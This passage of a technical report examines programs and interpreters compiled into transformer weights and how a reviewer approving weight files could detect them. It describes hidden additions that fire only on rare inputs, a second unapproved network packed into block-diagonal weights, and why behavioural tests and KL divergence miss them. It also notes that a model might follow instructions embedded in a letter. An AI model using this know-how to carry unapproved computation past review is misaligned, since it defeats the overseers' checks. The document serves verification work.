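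Two-number keys also make long runs faster. Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier key, so the millionth token needs about a million comparisons per head. With keys as points on a plane and the query as a direction, the best match is the point farthest in that direction. This point always lies on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would make around all the points. A suitable data structure can find it in a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the trace length, or about 20 for a million points. Standard inference code would do the same computation more slowly, so a reviewer can't rule out an interpreter in the weights just because the code has no special search routine.

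Percepta's largest demonstration runs a compiled Sudoku solver, which finished a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes. Each instruction takes at most five tokens, so 30,000 tokens a second is at least 6,000 instructions a second. By the same count, the hospital's limit of 1,000 generated tokens per letter would allow about 200 instructions. The larger input limit of 8,000 tokens could hold a program of well over a thousand instructions, if an instruction also takes five tokens in the prompt.

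### Loom's fixed-size state

Mehmet Kerem Turkcan's *Loom* uses the looped design of Giannou and colleagues but has 22 instructions instead of one and fits them into 8 layers. It saves layers by turning every operation into a subtraction. For example, to add 3 and 5, Loom computes 3 − (−5). Turkcan checked the subtraction layer on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers. The last layer corrects small errors in the memory and the program counter before the next pass.

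In Loom's default version, the whole machine is a grid of 155 rows and 1,024 columns, with 928 columns for instructions, 64 for data and 32 for the scratchpad. Each instruction is 30 bits, so the largest program is about 3.5 kilobytes, while the data memory is 64 bytes. Each pass executes one instruction, and the run ends when the program counter reaches zero. A compiler translates a subset of C into Loom's instructions. A playable Snake game uses 210 instructions and needs about 84 passes per frame. A Sudoku solver uses 284 instructions on a grid with half as many columns.

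*Loom*'s project page contrasts its program-independent weights with Percepta's interpreter, whose execution logic is in the weights. In both designs, though, the weights hold the interpreter and the program comes from outside. The important difference for a reviewer is in what happens to the state:

| | Percepta's interpreter | Loom |
|---|---|---|
| Where the program is | Tokens in the prompt | Columns of the starting grid |
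| Memory during a run | A trace that grows with every step | A grid that never grows |
| Cost of each step | Grows with the logarithm of the trace | Constant |
| Record of earlier steps | Stays in the trace | Overwritten unless the software saves it |

A request could list Loom's inputs as "none", which is accurate in the sense that no user types anything, but it would omit the program in the starting grid. The request would also need a hash of that grid. With that hash, the weights and the code, the reviewer would have everything that determines the run. Percepta's design leaves better evidence after a run, because anyone who saves the generated tokens can read each step.

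### Doubts about the demonstration

When Percepta published its post, readers could see the architecture but had no weights and no code for producing them. The post also left it unclear whether the weights came from training. One passage says that Percepta implemented the interpreter in the weights, and a later one says that the model "learns an interpreter". *Loom*'s project page lists the method as unspecified for this reason. The method matters because Percepta promises that the transformer will execute any correct solver correctly. Someone who calculates the weights can justify that promise by reasoning about each layer, whereas a trained interpreter would need testing on many programs.

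Percepta released code within about two weeks. Its GitHub page has a public project called transformer-vm, last updated on 25 March and described as "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". *MLX Python port of Percepta's transformer-vm*, an outside developer's unfinished translation for different software, lists "analytical weight construction" among the original's components. Percepta therefore almost certainly calculated the weights rather than training them, and "learns" was a poor choice of word.

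Oskar Austegard, a software architect, had already tested the idea using only the post. *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* describes how an AI system under his direction rebuilt the method in a day and a half. The rebuilt network had 12 instructions, 964 compiled parameters, and the same width and head size as Percepta's. Its trace matched that of an ordinary interpreter, token for token, on every test program, including Fibonacci numbers and multiplication by repeated addition. The project later expanded the set to 55 instructions modelled on part of WebAssembly, and its repository, *llm-as-computer*, reports a run of 1.2 million steps in 0.56 seconds in Python.

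The rebuild corrected the sign in the lookup key. It also showed that the search is fast because the scores rise to a single peak and then fall, so the software can find the peak without checking every point. At 50,000 entries, this was 35 times as fast as a full scan. The convex hull isn't the source of the speed, because points of the form (2*j*, −*j*²) all lie on the hull, so it discards none of them.

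Another developer's version, *llm provable computer*, follows Percepta's design in Rust and adds a cryptographic proof of which computation ran. These projects are good evidence for the method. They don't measure Percepta's speed or repeat its Sudoku result, but a reviewer has little reason to care about either, since a slower interpreter would raise the same problem.

*Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) is strong evidence that an interpreter can be trained as well as compiled, so its weights can be the continuous, ordinary-looking ones that gradient descent produces. Its standard decoder-only transformer trained on step-by-step runs of random programs in a language called MicroPy. It then predicted every token correctly on human-written programs that were not in the training data, though the result covers only one language and a fixed context window. Austegard's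 project had less success when it tried for a while to train an interpreter instead of compiling one. The trained network learned to fetch both numbers from the stack but often failed to add them, and at best it produced 39 perfect traces out of 50.

### Prompts as programs

Percepta's prompts contain code in a standard format, but a program doesn't have to look like code. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one finite transformer can compute anything computable, given the right prompt. The transformer stays the same for every function and input, and the prompt changes only with the function. Most of the Turing-machine constructions described earlier need a new network for each program, whereas this one has the same weight hash for all of them.

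Qiu, Xu and their co-authors couldn't simply write a Turing machine's rules into the prompt, because machines can have any number of states and the prompt has to use a fixed set of symbols. They designed a simpler machine with two tapes, A and B, and a short list of instructions. It can move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. Inputs use two cells per bit, with 10 for 0 and 11 for 1, so that the machine can tell a 0 from blank tape. A program that flips a single bit looks like this:

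| Line | Instruction |
|---|---|
| 0 | Move right on tape A |
| 1 | If the cell is 1, go to line 4 |
| 2 | Write 1 |
| 3 | If the cell is 1, go to line 5 |
| 4 | Write 0 |
| 5 | Halt |

For the input 0, the tape starts as 10. The machine moves to the second cell, finds a 0, writes a 1 and jumps to the end. This leaves 11, the code for 1. Deleting lines 1 to 3 gives a program that always answers 0. The transformer reads these instructions from the prompt and records each step of the run as a generated token. If a Turing machine needs *t* steps, the transformer needs on the order of *t* log *t* steps.

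This seems to conflict with the theorem of Qiao and colleagues that no single finite-precision transformer is Turing-complete, but the assumptions again differ. The prompting proof uses exact arithmetic and needs more bits as the run gets longer. It also relies on hardmax attention and computes queries and keys with small ReLU networks, where ordinary transformers use a single matrix. For runs of any fixed length, though, the required precision is finite, and the number of possible programs is still enormous.

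A network can also take programs from its input without being universal. Hu, Liu and colleagues, in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, a paper for the ICLR conference in 2026, study algorithms built on functions of the form

$$f(w^\top x - y).$$

Hu and colleagues prove that two softmax attention layers with frozen weights and no feed-forward layers can imitate every algorithm in a class that includes ridge regression and gradient descent. In linear regression, gradient descent improves $w$ using the error, which is the difference between the prediction $w^\top x$ and the correct answer $y$. The prompt encodes the algorithm's parameters so that the attention scores have large gaps, which force the heads to follow the intended calculation. *DeepThink* (2026) notes that the imitation is approximate and covers finite libraries of algorithms chosen in advance. This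 is much weaker than being able to run any program, but the same frozen weights can still carry out quite different jobs.

The input can even supply nearly all of the program. *Fixed Universal Transformers* (Liu, Andoni and Hsu, 2026) shows that a fixed transformer can simulate any transformer in a given class if the input embedding describes that transformer. Large enough networks with random weights can do this too, with probability 1. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) had earlier reported experiments in which random transformers could do decimal addition and check whether brackets balance when the inputs were suitably encoded.

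The embedding table is part of the hashed weight file, and the hospital's users can choose only tokens. If the software also accepted embedding vectors directly, a user could supply a program in a form with no readable text. The reviewer would then learn almost nothing from the main weights, which could be random numbers.

### What the proofs imply for ordinary models

An existence proof shows that suitable weights exist, not that the hospital's file contains them. Giannou and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-3 might use similar internal routines, but they urge caution because their design has nothing in common with how such models are trained. The same caution applies to the prompting theorem, because its transformer can interpret a small instruction set only as a result of someone putting that ability into its weights.

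*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) provides more direct evidence for trained models. It offers a proof that existing public language models are already universal, and describes programming them as a search for suitable prompts. Strict universality needs storage outside the network, as in Schuurmans's experiment, so the result concerns the decoding process as well as the weights. The proof also doesn't establish how hard it is to find a suitable prompt. If that takes more work than running the program on a laptop, someone who wants to misuse the model as a computer has little reason to do so.

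Reliability is another obstacle. If a trained model gets each step right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake. At 99.99% accuracy per step, the chance is 90%. A compiled interpreter working within its precision limits makes no such errors. The MicroPy result shows that training can also reach very high accuracy, at least when the training data consists of program runs.

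An ordinary language model is therefore somewhere between a fixed program and an exact interpreter. It follows instructions in its prompt, which is why customers want it, so the hash of its weights never completely determines what work it does. The hospital's system prompt asks for a summary, but a letter could contain other instructions, and the model might follow them. The reviewer can reasonably ask which kinds of program the model runs from its input, and how long a run it can sustain. The answers would be very different for a file with a compiled interpreter inside than for a plain summariser, even if both wrote equally good summaries. Such files exist. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* mentions that engineers have built processors into pretrained Qwen models.

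### Programs in more than one place

An interpreter in the weights may run a program that is also stored in the weights, so finding one doesn't prove that the program comes from the input. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) constructs a looped transformer of this kind. One part of the network writes an encoded program from the weights into the context, and a fixed interpreter in another part decodes and runs it. The interpreter stays the same size whichever program it runs, and only the part that stores the program grows. Here, the weight hash fixes the program, provided that nothing in the user's input can replace it.

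The program can also be in a second file, as in *Program-as-Weights*, where the fixed model is the interpreter. On that paper's benchmark, this setup matches prompting a 32-billion-parameter model while using about one-fiftieth of the memory, which gives customers a legitimate reason to file such requests.

| Where the program is | Example | What the approval must identify |
|---|---|---|
| In the main weights | `frac_prevs` | The weight file |
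| In the main weights, next to an interpreter | *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* | The weight file, with evidence that inputs can't replace the program |
| In a second weight file | *Program-as-Weights* | Both files |
| In a starting grid | Loom; Giannou and colleagues | The weight file and the grid |
| In the prompt | Percepta; *Ask, and it shall be given* | The weight file and the prompt, or limits on the prompt |

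A customer can sometimes move a program from the bottom row to the top. Percepta's post suggests compiling programs directly into weights so that they no longer have to appear as tokens, and the component list for Percepta's released code includes a "specialization path", which apparently does this. A reviewer unwilling to approve an interpreter could instead ask for a specialised file with one program built in and its own hash. The customer would need a new file and a new approval for each program. The reviewer would still have to confirm that the specialised file no longer accepts other programs, which the hash can't show.

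## Comparing a modified model with its original

In October and November 2026, several developers built exact programs into pretrained language models that still hold ordinary conversations. They all started from public models, so a reviewer could compare each modified checkpoint (a saved file of weights) with its original by testing both models and examining both files.

### Arithmetic circuits in two language models

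In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, Tanmay Sah, an independent researcher, adds arithmetic circuits to IBM's Granite 4.2 3B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B. A compiler calculates their weights without training. The circuits add and subtract whole numbers up to 999,999 and multiply smaller ones. When the text contains "4812 + 977 =", the circuit raises the score of the correct digits, and the model then continues the sentence as usual.

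The circuit in Granite has at most 1.33 million non-zero weights, or 0.036% of the original model's 3.66 billion. The one in Qwen has at most 2.39 million, or 0.057% of the original Qwen's weights.

| Test | Granite, original | Granite, modified | Qwen, original | Qwen, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 arithmetic problems, numbers of one to six digits | 15.67% | 97.08% | 47.33% | 99.50% |
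| GSM8K, 1,319 school word problems | 73.16% | 74.15% | 75.59% | 76.35% |
| ARC-Challenge, 1,172 science questions | 75.17% | 75.26% | 92.49% | 92.41% |
| MMLU-Pro, 1,000 knowledge questions | 27.70% | 27.60% | 42.80% | 42.60% |

The first row counts answers that begin with the right number. The circuit's digits were correct for 99.17% of the problems in Granite and for all 1,200 in Qwen. The small gap apparently arises because the language model sometimes extends the number after the circuit has finished.

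The modified models performed almost the same as the originals on the language tests. Sah set a maximum acceptable loss for each test before running it, and both models stayed within all seven limits. On the 4,392 questions in the main set, Granite gained 0.46 percentage points and Qwen gained 0.23.

Sah also tested for false triggers, which are inputs that activate a circuit when they shouldn't. Of the 11,134 inputs, 5,000 came from real text collections, and most of the others were near misses, such as dates, decimals, web addresses and seven-digit numbers. The circuits added exactly zero to the output every time. For a random sample, that result would put the true false-trigger rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested.

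A finer comparison looks at the probabilities that two models give to the next token. KL divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Here $P(x)$ is the original model's probability for token $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the modified model's. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability. If the original gives two tokens 50% each and the modified model gives them 52% and 48%, the divergence is 0.0008. On ordinary text, Sah measured an average divergence of 0.0014 for Granite and 0.0007 for Qwen.

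A low divergence on ordinary text can be misleading, because a model can score well on this measure and still get much worse at word problems. An earlier version of the Granite circuit had the same divergence as the final one, 0.0014, but the model's accuracy on 60 word problems fell from 68% to 37%. Granite's tokens hold up to three digits each, but this version wrote its answers one digit at a time, and the model often misread the unfamiliar tokens. The circuit had calculated correctly in 18 of the 19 problems that went wrong.

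### Why normalisation was an obstacle

Tracr's compiled models leave out layer normalisation, but a circuit added to a pretrained model has to work with it. Before each layer, Granite and Qwen divide the list of numbers at a position by its root mean square. If the circuit has stored a 7 there, the next layer receives 7λ, where λ depends on everything else in the list and can vary more than 250-fold. A test such as "is this at least 5?" then gives the wrong answer for many values of λ. A bias would usually fix this, but these feed-forward layers have none.

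Sah's circuits therefore also store a 1 as a reference. The next layer reads this as λ, and dividing 7λ by λ gives back the 7. A feed-forward layer can't divide directly, but it can add up many units that multiply their inputs by different scales. If *r* is the reference and *v* the value, both as the layer reads them, then

$$\frac{12\Delta}{\pi^2}\sum_k \mathrm{SiLU}\!\left(-e^{k\Delta} r\right)\left(-e^{k\Delta} v\right) \approx \frac{v}{r}$$

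SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, equal to $s/(1+e^{-s})$. With Δ = 0.55, each unit's scale is about 1.73 times the previous one's. If λ grows by that factor, each unit outputs what its neighbour did before, and the sum barely changes because the units at the two ends contribute almost nothing. When Sah used a single scale instead, arithmetic accuracy fell from 97% to 8% in Granite and from nearly 100% to 20% in Qwen.

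The circuits also need space of their own in the residual stream. Sah widens it from 2,560 numbers to 3,700 in Granite and to 5,115 in Qwen, with no connections between the old and new parts of the weight matrices. The extra entries alter the root mean square, because the model now averages over a longer list. Multiplying the original normalisation weights by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2560}{3700}} \approx 0.83$$

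corrects this in Granite. Without the correction, accuracy on ARC-Challenge dropped by 19 points in Granite and 54 in Qwen.

A standard weight file also stores the zeros in the widened matrices, so Granite grows from 3.66 to 7.23 billion weights and Qwen from 4.21 to 10.22 billion. More than 99.9% of the added weights are zero. Sah also offers a compact form that keeps the original matrices at their old width and stores the circuit in an extra 15.2 megabytes for Granite or 27.9 for Qwen. That form needs special inference code, so it would change the code line of a request as well as the weight line.

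### A processor in front of Qwen

Sah's circuits do a fixed kind of arithmetic. *Qwenputer* (Agrawal, 2026) adds a whole 32-bit RISC-V processor to Qwen 3.5 4B, in 11 new layers placed before the original 32. Standard compilers support RISC-V, and the processor can run programs in C and MicroPython. The combined model is therefore an interpreter as well as a language model.

Its memory uses the kind of recurrent layer that Qwen already has. With the gate and the write strength both set to 1, the update described earlier for Gated DeltaNet becomes, in Qwen's version without the factor of 2,

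$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - k_t k_t^\top\right) + v_t k_t^\top$$

If the key $k_t$ has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, the layer works as exact, addressable memory. The first term erases one slot of the state, and the second writes the new value there. For example, a state holding 5, 8 and 2 becomes 5, 9 and 2 when the key is (0, 1, 0) and the value is 9.

Each processor instruction takes a few generated tokens, which give the address to write, the value and an end-of-step marker. Agrawal reports that the processor passes the official RISC-V tests and has run 18 million instructions without an error. Qwen's own weights stay the same. The language model requests calculations in the tool-call format it learned in training, and the processor layers, not an outside tool, write the reply. However, a small program called RvChat has to load the processor's firmware into the recurrent state and keep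 the processor's tokens out of Qwen's layers. The weight file alone would therefore not run as intended in the hospital's software, and an approval would have to identify the firmware too, as with the starting grid in Loom.

On three sets of arithmetic problems, Agrawal compared the plain model, Qwenputer and the plain model with a Python tool:

| Problem set | Plain Qwen | Qwenputer | Qwen with Python |
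|---|---|---|---|
| Large divisions | 72.5% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Large multiplications | 55% | 97.5% | 100% |
| Longer chains of both | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |

Each set has only 40 problems, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwenputer, Gated DeltaNet 상태를 RAM으로 취급하여 가중치에 RISC-V CPU를 넣은 실험적 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Each difference between the last two columns is therefore one problem. According to the same summary, a 100% score on the NUPA benchmark in Agrawal's chart came from an earlier version with a simpler processor.

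A later project, QwenPU, adds a unit that works on many numbers at once. Chawla and Dhiman (2026) explain in *LM²* that the enlarged processor can run stories260K, a language model with 260,000 parameters, as a C program. A reviewer who approved this checkpoint as "a version of Qwen" would also have approved a second language model. The second model is tiny and writes children's stories, but the reviewer wants to prevent any unapproved model from running inside an approved one. Other developers have built a file system and a multi-lane processor into Qwen models, and dbreunig's *nesformer* contains the processor of the NES game console.

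Some additions of this kind would be welcome. Agrawal has also written about compiling monitoring tools into a model's weights, where the model can't tamper with them.

### A story generator inside a chat model

QwenPU runs its small language model one instruction at a time, which is very slow. Chawla and Dhiman instead compile the inner network's calculations directly into new layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B, so each forward pass produces one character of the story.

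They could do this because they trained the inner network with compilation in mind. Its hidden units are threshold gates like those described earlier, and the training keeps every sum in a range narrow enough for bfloat16 to represent the calculation exactly. The network chooses each character from a set of 64. Its input is the last 16 characters and the results of eight memory lookups, each of which returns the character that followed the most recent similar piece of text. It has 5.7 million non-zero weights and took 73 minutes to train on one GPU. The stories are weak, and the people in them get mixed up within a few sentences.

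The merged model has 40 new layers before Qwen's original 24. Its residual stream grows from 1,024 to 5,632 numbers, and its vocabulary gains 8,192 special tokens for story characters. The checkpoint takes 18.1 gigabytes, about 11 times the size of 0.8 billion weights stored at two bytes each. The new layers output exactly zero on ordinary text, and a flag switches off the contribution of Qwen's original layers on story characters.

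Chawla and Dhiman compared the merged model with the original on 16 prompts. The mean KL divergence was 6.65 × 10⁻⁴, about the same as changing a 50–50 choice between two tokens to 51.8–48.2. They also had both models write 32 tokens, taking the most probable token at each step, and 15 of the 16 continuations were identical. In a second build, based on Qwen3.5-4B, the divergence was nearly the same at 6.90 × 10⁻⁴, but only 11 continuations matched.

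Sixteen prompts are too few for a firm conclusion. Only one continuation changed, but the true share of changed continuations could plausibly be as high as 30%, and the two builds may not really differ. The remaining divergence is probably mostly rounding. *Qwenputerの中身をほどく* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Agrawal's project, gives a divergence of 6 × 10⁻⁴ for Qwenputer on text, against a noise floor of 5 × 10⁻⁴. The figure is second-hand and for a different addition, but it suggests that a reviewer would struggle to tell either model from its original on ordinary prompts.

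Testing the whole system revealed errors that the comparison on 16 prompts could not, because that comparison left out the program that decides when to start the story generator. This program runs outside the network. It prompts Qwen to answer whether each message requests a story, and starts the generator if "yes" scores higher than "no". In a test of 60 messages, it started the generator for all 30 story requests. It also did so for 4 of the other 30 messages, including one about the history of the Eiffel Tower, and a user would certainly notice getting a children's story in reply.

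### Adapters and direct edits

The additions described so far are exact programs, except for the training of Chawla and Dhiman's inner network. Other methods change a model's behavior with learned or hand-edited weights and can leave much smaller traces in the file.

In *Program-as-Weights*, the small file that holds most of the program is a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter supplies two thin matrices *A* and *B*, and the model uses *W* + *BA* instead of *W*. The compiler consists of two language models with 4 billion parameters each. One writes a short restatement of the task for the prompt, and the other produces the adapter, which has about 38.5 million parameters and takes up 23 megabytes when compressed. On a benchmark of everyday text tasks, the fixed model that runs the programs scores 73.78% with them and 9.84% with ordinary prompts.

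The main weight file never changes, so a behavioural comparison without the adapter would show no difference. If the comparison included an adapter, the result would depend on which one the software had loaded.

Weight-Space Programming needs no additional file. A strong language model examines another model's weights and edits some of them, without the usual gradient-descent training. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, quotes the abstract of the paper by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues that named the method. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found a fault that made Qwen3.5-0.8B reason in loops, and fixed it by changing 0.016% of the weights. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

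Willison also mentions that Matthew Honnibal called the paper misleading because it mixes reading raw weights with running code to analyse them, and that Sean Goedecke argued that Astra's repair followed the same steps a human researcher would take. Neither objection matters much to a reviewer, since the edited file exists either way. Hugging Face lists RikiyaT's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-weight-space-programming* at 0.9 billion parameters, so a reviewer can't detect the edit from its size.

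*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) tested the method under controlled conditions. Skianis and Likas gave four editor models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding a word's opposite, and asked them to edit Qwen2.5-0.5B so that it could do the task without examples in its prompt. The original model scored between 0% and 3%. In the runs that Claude Fable 5.1 finished, the edited models averaged 88.5%, and the median edit changed 8,512 weights, or 0.002% of the model.

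In many of the edits, part of a feed-forward unit detects the format of the task's prompt, and the rest adds a shift that steers the model towards the right kind of answer. The unit does almost nothing for other prompts. When Skianis and Likas asked the same things in a question-and-answer format, the accuracy of Fable's edits fell to 13%. A reviewer who didn't know the right format could easily conclude that the edited model had no new ability.

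They also measured perplexity, a standard score for predicting text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Most edits left perplexity unchanged, but edits by Gemini 4 Argon lowered accuracy on other tasks by 13 points on average, and two of those edits changed only 4,478 weights. In another experiment, Gemini built exact digit-by-digit circuits for doubling a number and for adding seven. Both were always right on unseen numbers, but perplexity rose to 34 with one and to 752,686 with the other, which is worse than guessing tokens at random. An exact program can therefore still be noticeable in ordinary use. Sah's and Agrawal's compilers keep the program separate from the language model by giving it its own space.

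### What the reviewer would notice

The reviewer can see most of these additions without running anything. The table converts Chawla and Dhiman's file sizes to weight counts at two bytes per weight. The Qwenputer figure comes from its model card, divagr1925's *Qwen3.5-4B-Qwenputer*.

| Modification | Layers | Width | Weights, in billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in Granite 4.2 3B | 40, as before | 2,560 → 3,700 | 3.7 → 7.2 |
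| Arithmetic in Qwen 3.5 4B | 32, as before | 2,560 → 5,115 | 4.2 → 10.2 |
| Qwenputer | 32 → 43 | wider | 4.2 → 9 |
| Story generator in Qwen3.5-0.8B | 24 → 64 | 1,024 → 5,632 | 0.8 → about 9 |
| Story generator in Qwen3.5-4B | 32 → 48 | 2,560 → 11,776 | 4.2 → about 28 |
| *Program-as-Weights* adapter | as before | as before | extra file with 0.04 |
| Astra's edit of Qwen3.5-0.8B | as before | as before | as before |

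If the customer names the public model, the reviewer could look up its published settings and find the first five changes by comparing them with the architecture line of the request. Running time would be another clue. With the arithmetic circuits in a standard file, Granite took 348 milliseconds to process a 2,048-token text on an Nvidia A100, compared with 96 for the original.

Behavioural tests are much less consistent. A few six-digit sums would reveal the change in Sah's Granite, but a test containing only science questions would show no difference. Random testing is also likely to miss an addition that responds only to rare inputs. If it responds to one prompt in a million, a test with 4,392 random prompts has about a 0.4% chance of including one. Measuring mean KL divergence hardly helps, because even a large divergence of 10 on that one prompt would raise the long-run average by only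 0.00001, far less than rounding does. Sah likewise warns that benchmarks and perplexity cannot reliably detect an addition that responds only to a particular input. The paper recommends checking matrix sizes against the official settings, scanning for unusual blocks of zeros and extreme constants, and verifying the hashes of published files.

For the last row of the table, the reviewer would have to subtract one weight file from the other. This shows which weights changed but not what the change does, and the number of changed weights is a poor guide to the change's importance. In Skianis and Likas's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning changed every weight in the model, while Fable's edits covered the same tasks by changing a few thousand. A hospital that had fine-tuned a public model on its own letters would therefore have an innocent reason for submitting a file that differs from the original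 almost everywhere. If the hospital had trained its model from scratch, the reviewer would have no original to subtract.

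## Estimating how much other work a run could carry

A reviewer with no original to compare against can still estimate how much unapproved work a run has room for. The universality proofs show that a computation is possible, but some possible computations take too many operations to be a concern. Overhead is the number of operations the hardware performs for each useful operation of the embedded program, so an overhead of 1 means that no operations are wasted.

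### The price of two story generators

The two story generators that developers have built into Qwen models allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes dense execution, as in standard inference code, where the hardware multiplies by every weight in the file once per token, including the zeros.

Chawla and Dhiman's merged checkpoint takes 18.1 gigabytes. At two bytes per weight, that is about 9 billion weights, so each token costs about 9 billion operations. One step of the inner network takes about 1.26 million, which gives

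$$\frac{9.05 \times 10^9}{1.26 \times 10^6} \approx 7{,}000.$$

The inner network has 5.7 million non-zero weights but uses fewer than a quarter of them at each step. Its first layer is mostly a lookup table, and each neuron reads one entry from it for each of its 24 inputs.

QwenPU runs its story generator as a program on an emulated processor. Its 26.7-gigabyte checkpoint holds about 13 billion weights, but each host token advances the inner network by only about six operations. Chawla and Dhiman derived that figure from QwenPU's reported 53,000 host tokens for each token of the inner model. The overhead is therefore about 2 billion host weights per inner operation.

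They warn against reading too much into such counts. Adding a number from a table and multiplying two floating-point numbers take different amounts of energy and time, so their figures measure neither energy use nor speed. The two systems also have different hosts and inner networks, and the difference in inner networks greatly affects the comparison. QwenPU's overhead is about 300,000 times higher, but it uses only about 37,000 times as many operations per character of story. Its inner network needs roughly 150,000 operations per character, against 1.26 million for Chawla and Dhiman's, and still predicts text better (0.894 bits per character against 1.145, where lower is better). So part of Chawla and Dhiman's lower overhead comes from an inner network that does more work for a worse result.

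Overhead also depends on the code. Chawla and Dhiman wrote a faster version that skips Qwen's original layers while it writes a story. It generates 85 to 90 characters a second on one Nvidia L4, while an earlier, somewhat larger build generated about 7 when every character passed through the full model. The weights are the same with or without the shortcut, so a reviewer would have to look for it in the code.

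QwenPU uses 25,000 tokens per character, so it would produce no characters at the hospital, where each letter is allowed 1,000 tokens and nothing carries over to the next letter. If work did carry over, the daily allowance of 20 million generated tokens would produce 800 characters. The directly compiled network would write one character per token.

### Why a second network is cheap to carry

A second neural network can have a far lower overhead than either story generator. Suppose someone places two networks of equal width side by side in one larger network, with no connections between them. Each weight matrix then has the block-diagonal form

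$$\begin{pmatrix} A & 0 \\ 0 & B \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} Ax \\ By \end{pmatrix}$$

If *A* and *B* are *d* by *d*, dense execution takes $4d^2$ multiplications, of which $2d^2$ are useful. The hardware does about twice the work the two networks require together, or four times what the second requires alone. Attention scores add no waste, since each head can belong to one network.

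The hospital's network is 4,096 wide, which leaves room for two networks of width 2,048. Each would have about 1.6 billion weights in its blocks, and half of the file's block weights would be zero. The file size, architecture settings and operation count would match those of one network of the full width, but a scan for blocks of zeros would detect the difference. The two networks would share the normalisation step, so neither would behave exactly as it would alone.

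A smaller second network has a higher overhead but adds less compute to the run. If it has a tenth of the first network's width, the merged matrices have 1.1² = 1.21 times as many entries as the first network's, so the run takes 21% more compute. They have 121 times as many entries as the second network's, so its overhead is 121.

Special code can remove most of this waste. In *A CPU Inside an LLM*, a compact form of the arithmetic circuits that leaves out the added zeros cuts GPU memory use by more than 40%. A reviewer who approves code for sparse matrices should therefore assume an overhead close to 1.

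The overhead is low because the hardware and the inner network do the same kind of work. Each weight of the inner network needs one weight of the host, and a single pass uses all of them in parallel. An emulated processor executes one instruction at a time, so the hardware multiplies by billions of weights to complete a few additions. A larger host increases the computation needed for each emulated step, but it also has more room for an inner network.

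Chawla and Dhiman's system is also a neural network, so its overhead of 7,000 has other causes. The inner network is tiny compared with its host. It also needs a lot of machinery around its three hidden layers, including eight memory tables and 2,016 pairwise comparisons to pick the highest-scoring character. All of this takes up 40 wide layers that are mostly zeros. In their larger build, with about 28 billion weights, the overhead rises to roughly 22,000.

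### What fits into 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a data centre has approval for 10²⁶ operations, counting each multiplication and each addition separately. (Overhead is a ratio, so counting this way doesn't change it.) The table converts the useful part of those operations into time on one Nvidia A100 at its peak speed of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Embedded work | Overhead | Useful operations | Time on one A100 |
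|---|---|---|---|
| Second network of equal width | 4 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2,500 years |
| Network compiled as by Chawla and Dhiman | 7,000 | 1.4 × 10²² | 17 months |
| Network run on an emulated processor, as in QwenPU | 2 billion | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 3 minutes |

The first row should worry a reviewer most, because a quarter of the budget could go to a network that nobody approved. The second row is less reassuring than the factor of 7,000 makes it seem. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token, with 20 tokens for each weight, so 1.4 × 10²² operations would train a model with about 11 billion weights. However, Chawla and Dhiman trained their network beforehand in the ordinary way, and their circuits only run it.

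Emulation makes little sense for anything large. The budget allows about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ passes through QwenPU, and if an ordinary instruction takes five passes, a laptop core running three billion instructions a second could do the same work in about three days. The remaining concern is small programs whose results matter, such as one that decrypts a short message, because they may need so few steps that they fit within the budget even with a huge overhead.

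The hospital's letters and summaries come to at most 180 million tokens a day, or about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. At that rate, the hospital would take about 100,000 years to use up the budget.

### Training inside a forward pass

Training is a special case because its product outlasts the calculation. For simple inner models, training with forward passes alone is surprisingly direct.

Suppose the text contains two examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and answers 2 and 4, and the inner model is *y* = *wx* with *w* starting at 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error sets *w* to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 1, so the prediction for a new input of 3 is 3. An attention head without the softmax gets the same answer without ever calculating *w*. Its scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, and its values are 2 and 4, so the weighted sum is 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplying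 by 0.1 gives 3.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) builds on this correspondence, using one attention layer for each gradient descent step. Later constructions handle other small models. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) approximates *L* steps on a two-layer network with 2*L* transformer layers. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) uses ordinary softmax attention and needs *L* layers for exactly *L* steps, but its inner model is only a logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier.

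*Trainable Transformer in Transformer* (Panigrahi, Malladi and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest inner models. Its design is a transformer that fine-tunes a complete language model within one forward pass. The first part of the input text serves as training data, and the updated inner model then predicts the rest. About a third of the outer network's weights run the inner model forward, another third compute its gradients, and the last third apply the update.

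| Inner model | Weights in the outer network | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 1.2 billion | 10 |
| OPT-350M | 3.4 billion | 10 |
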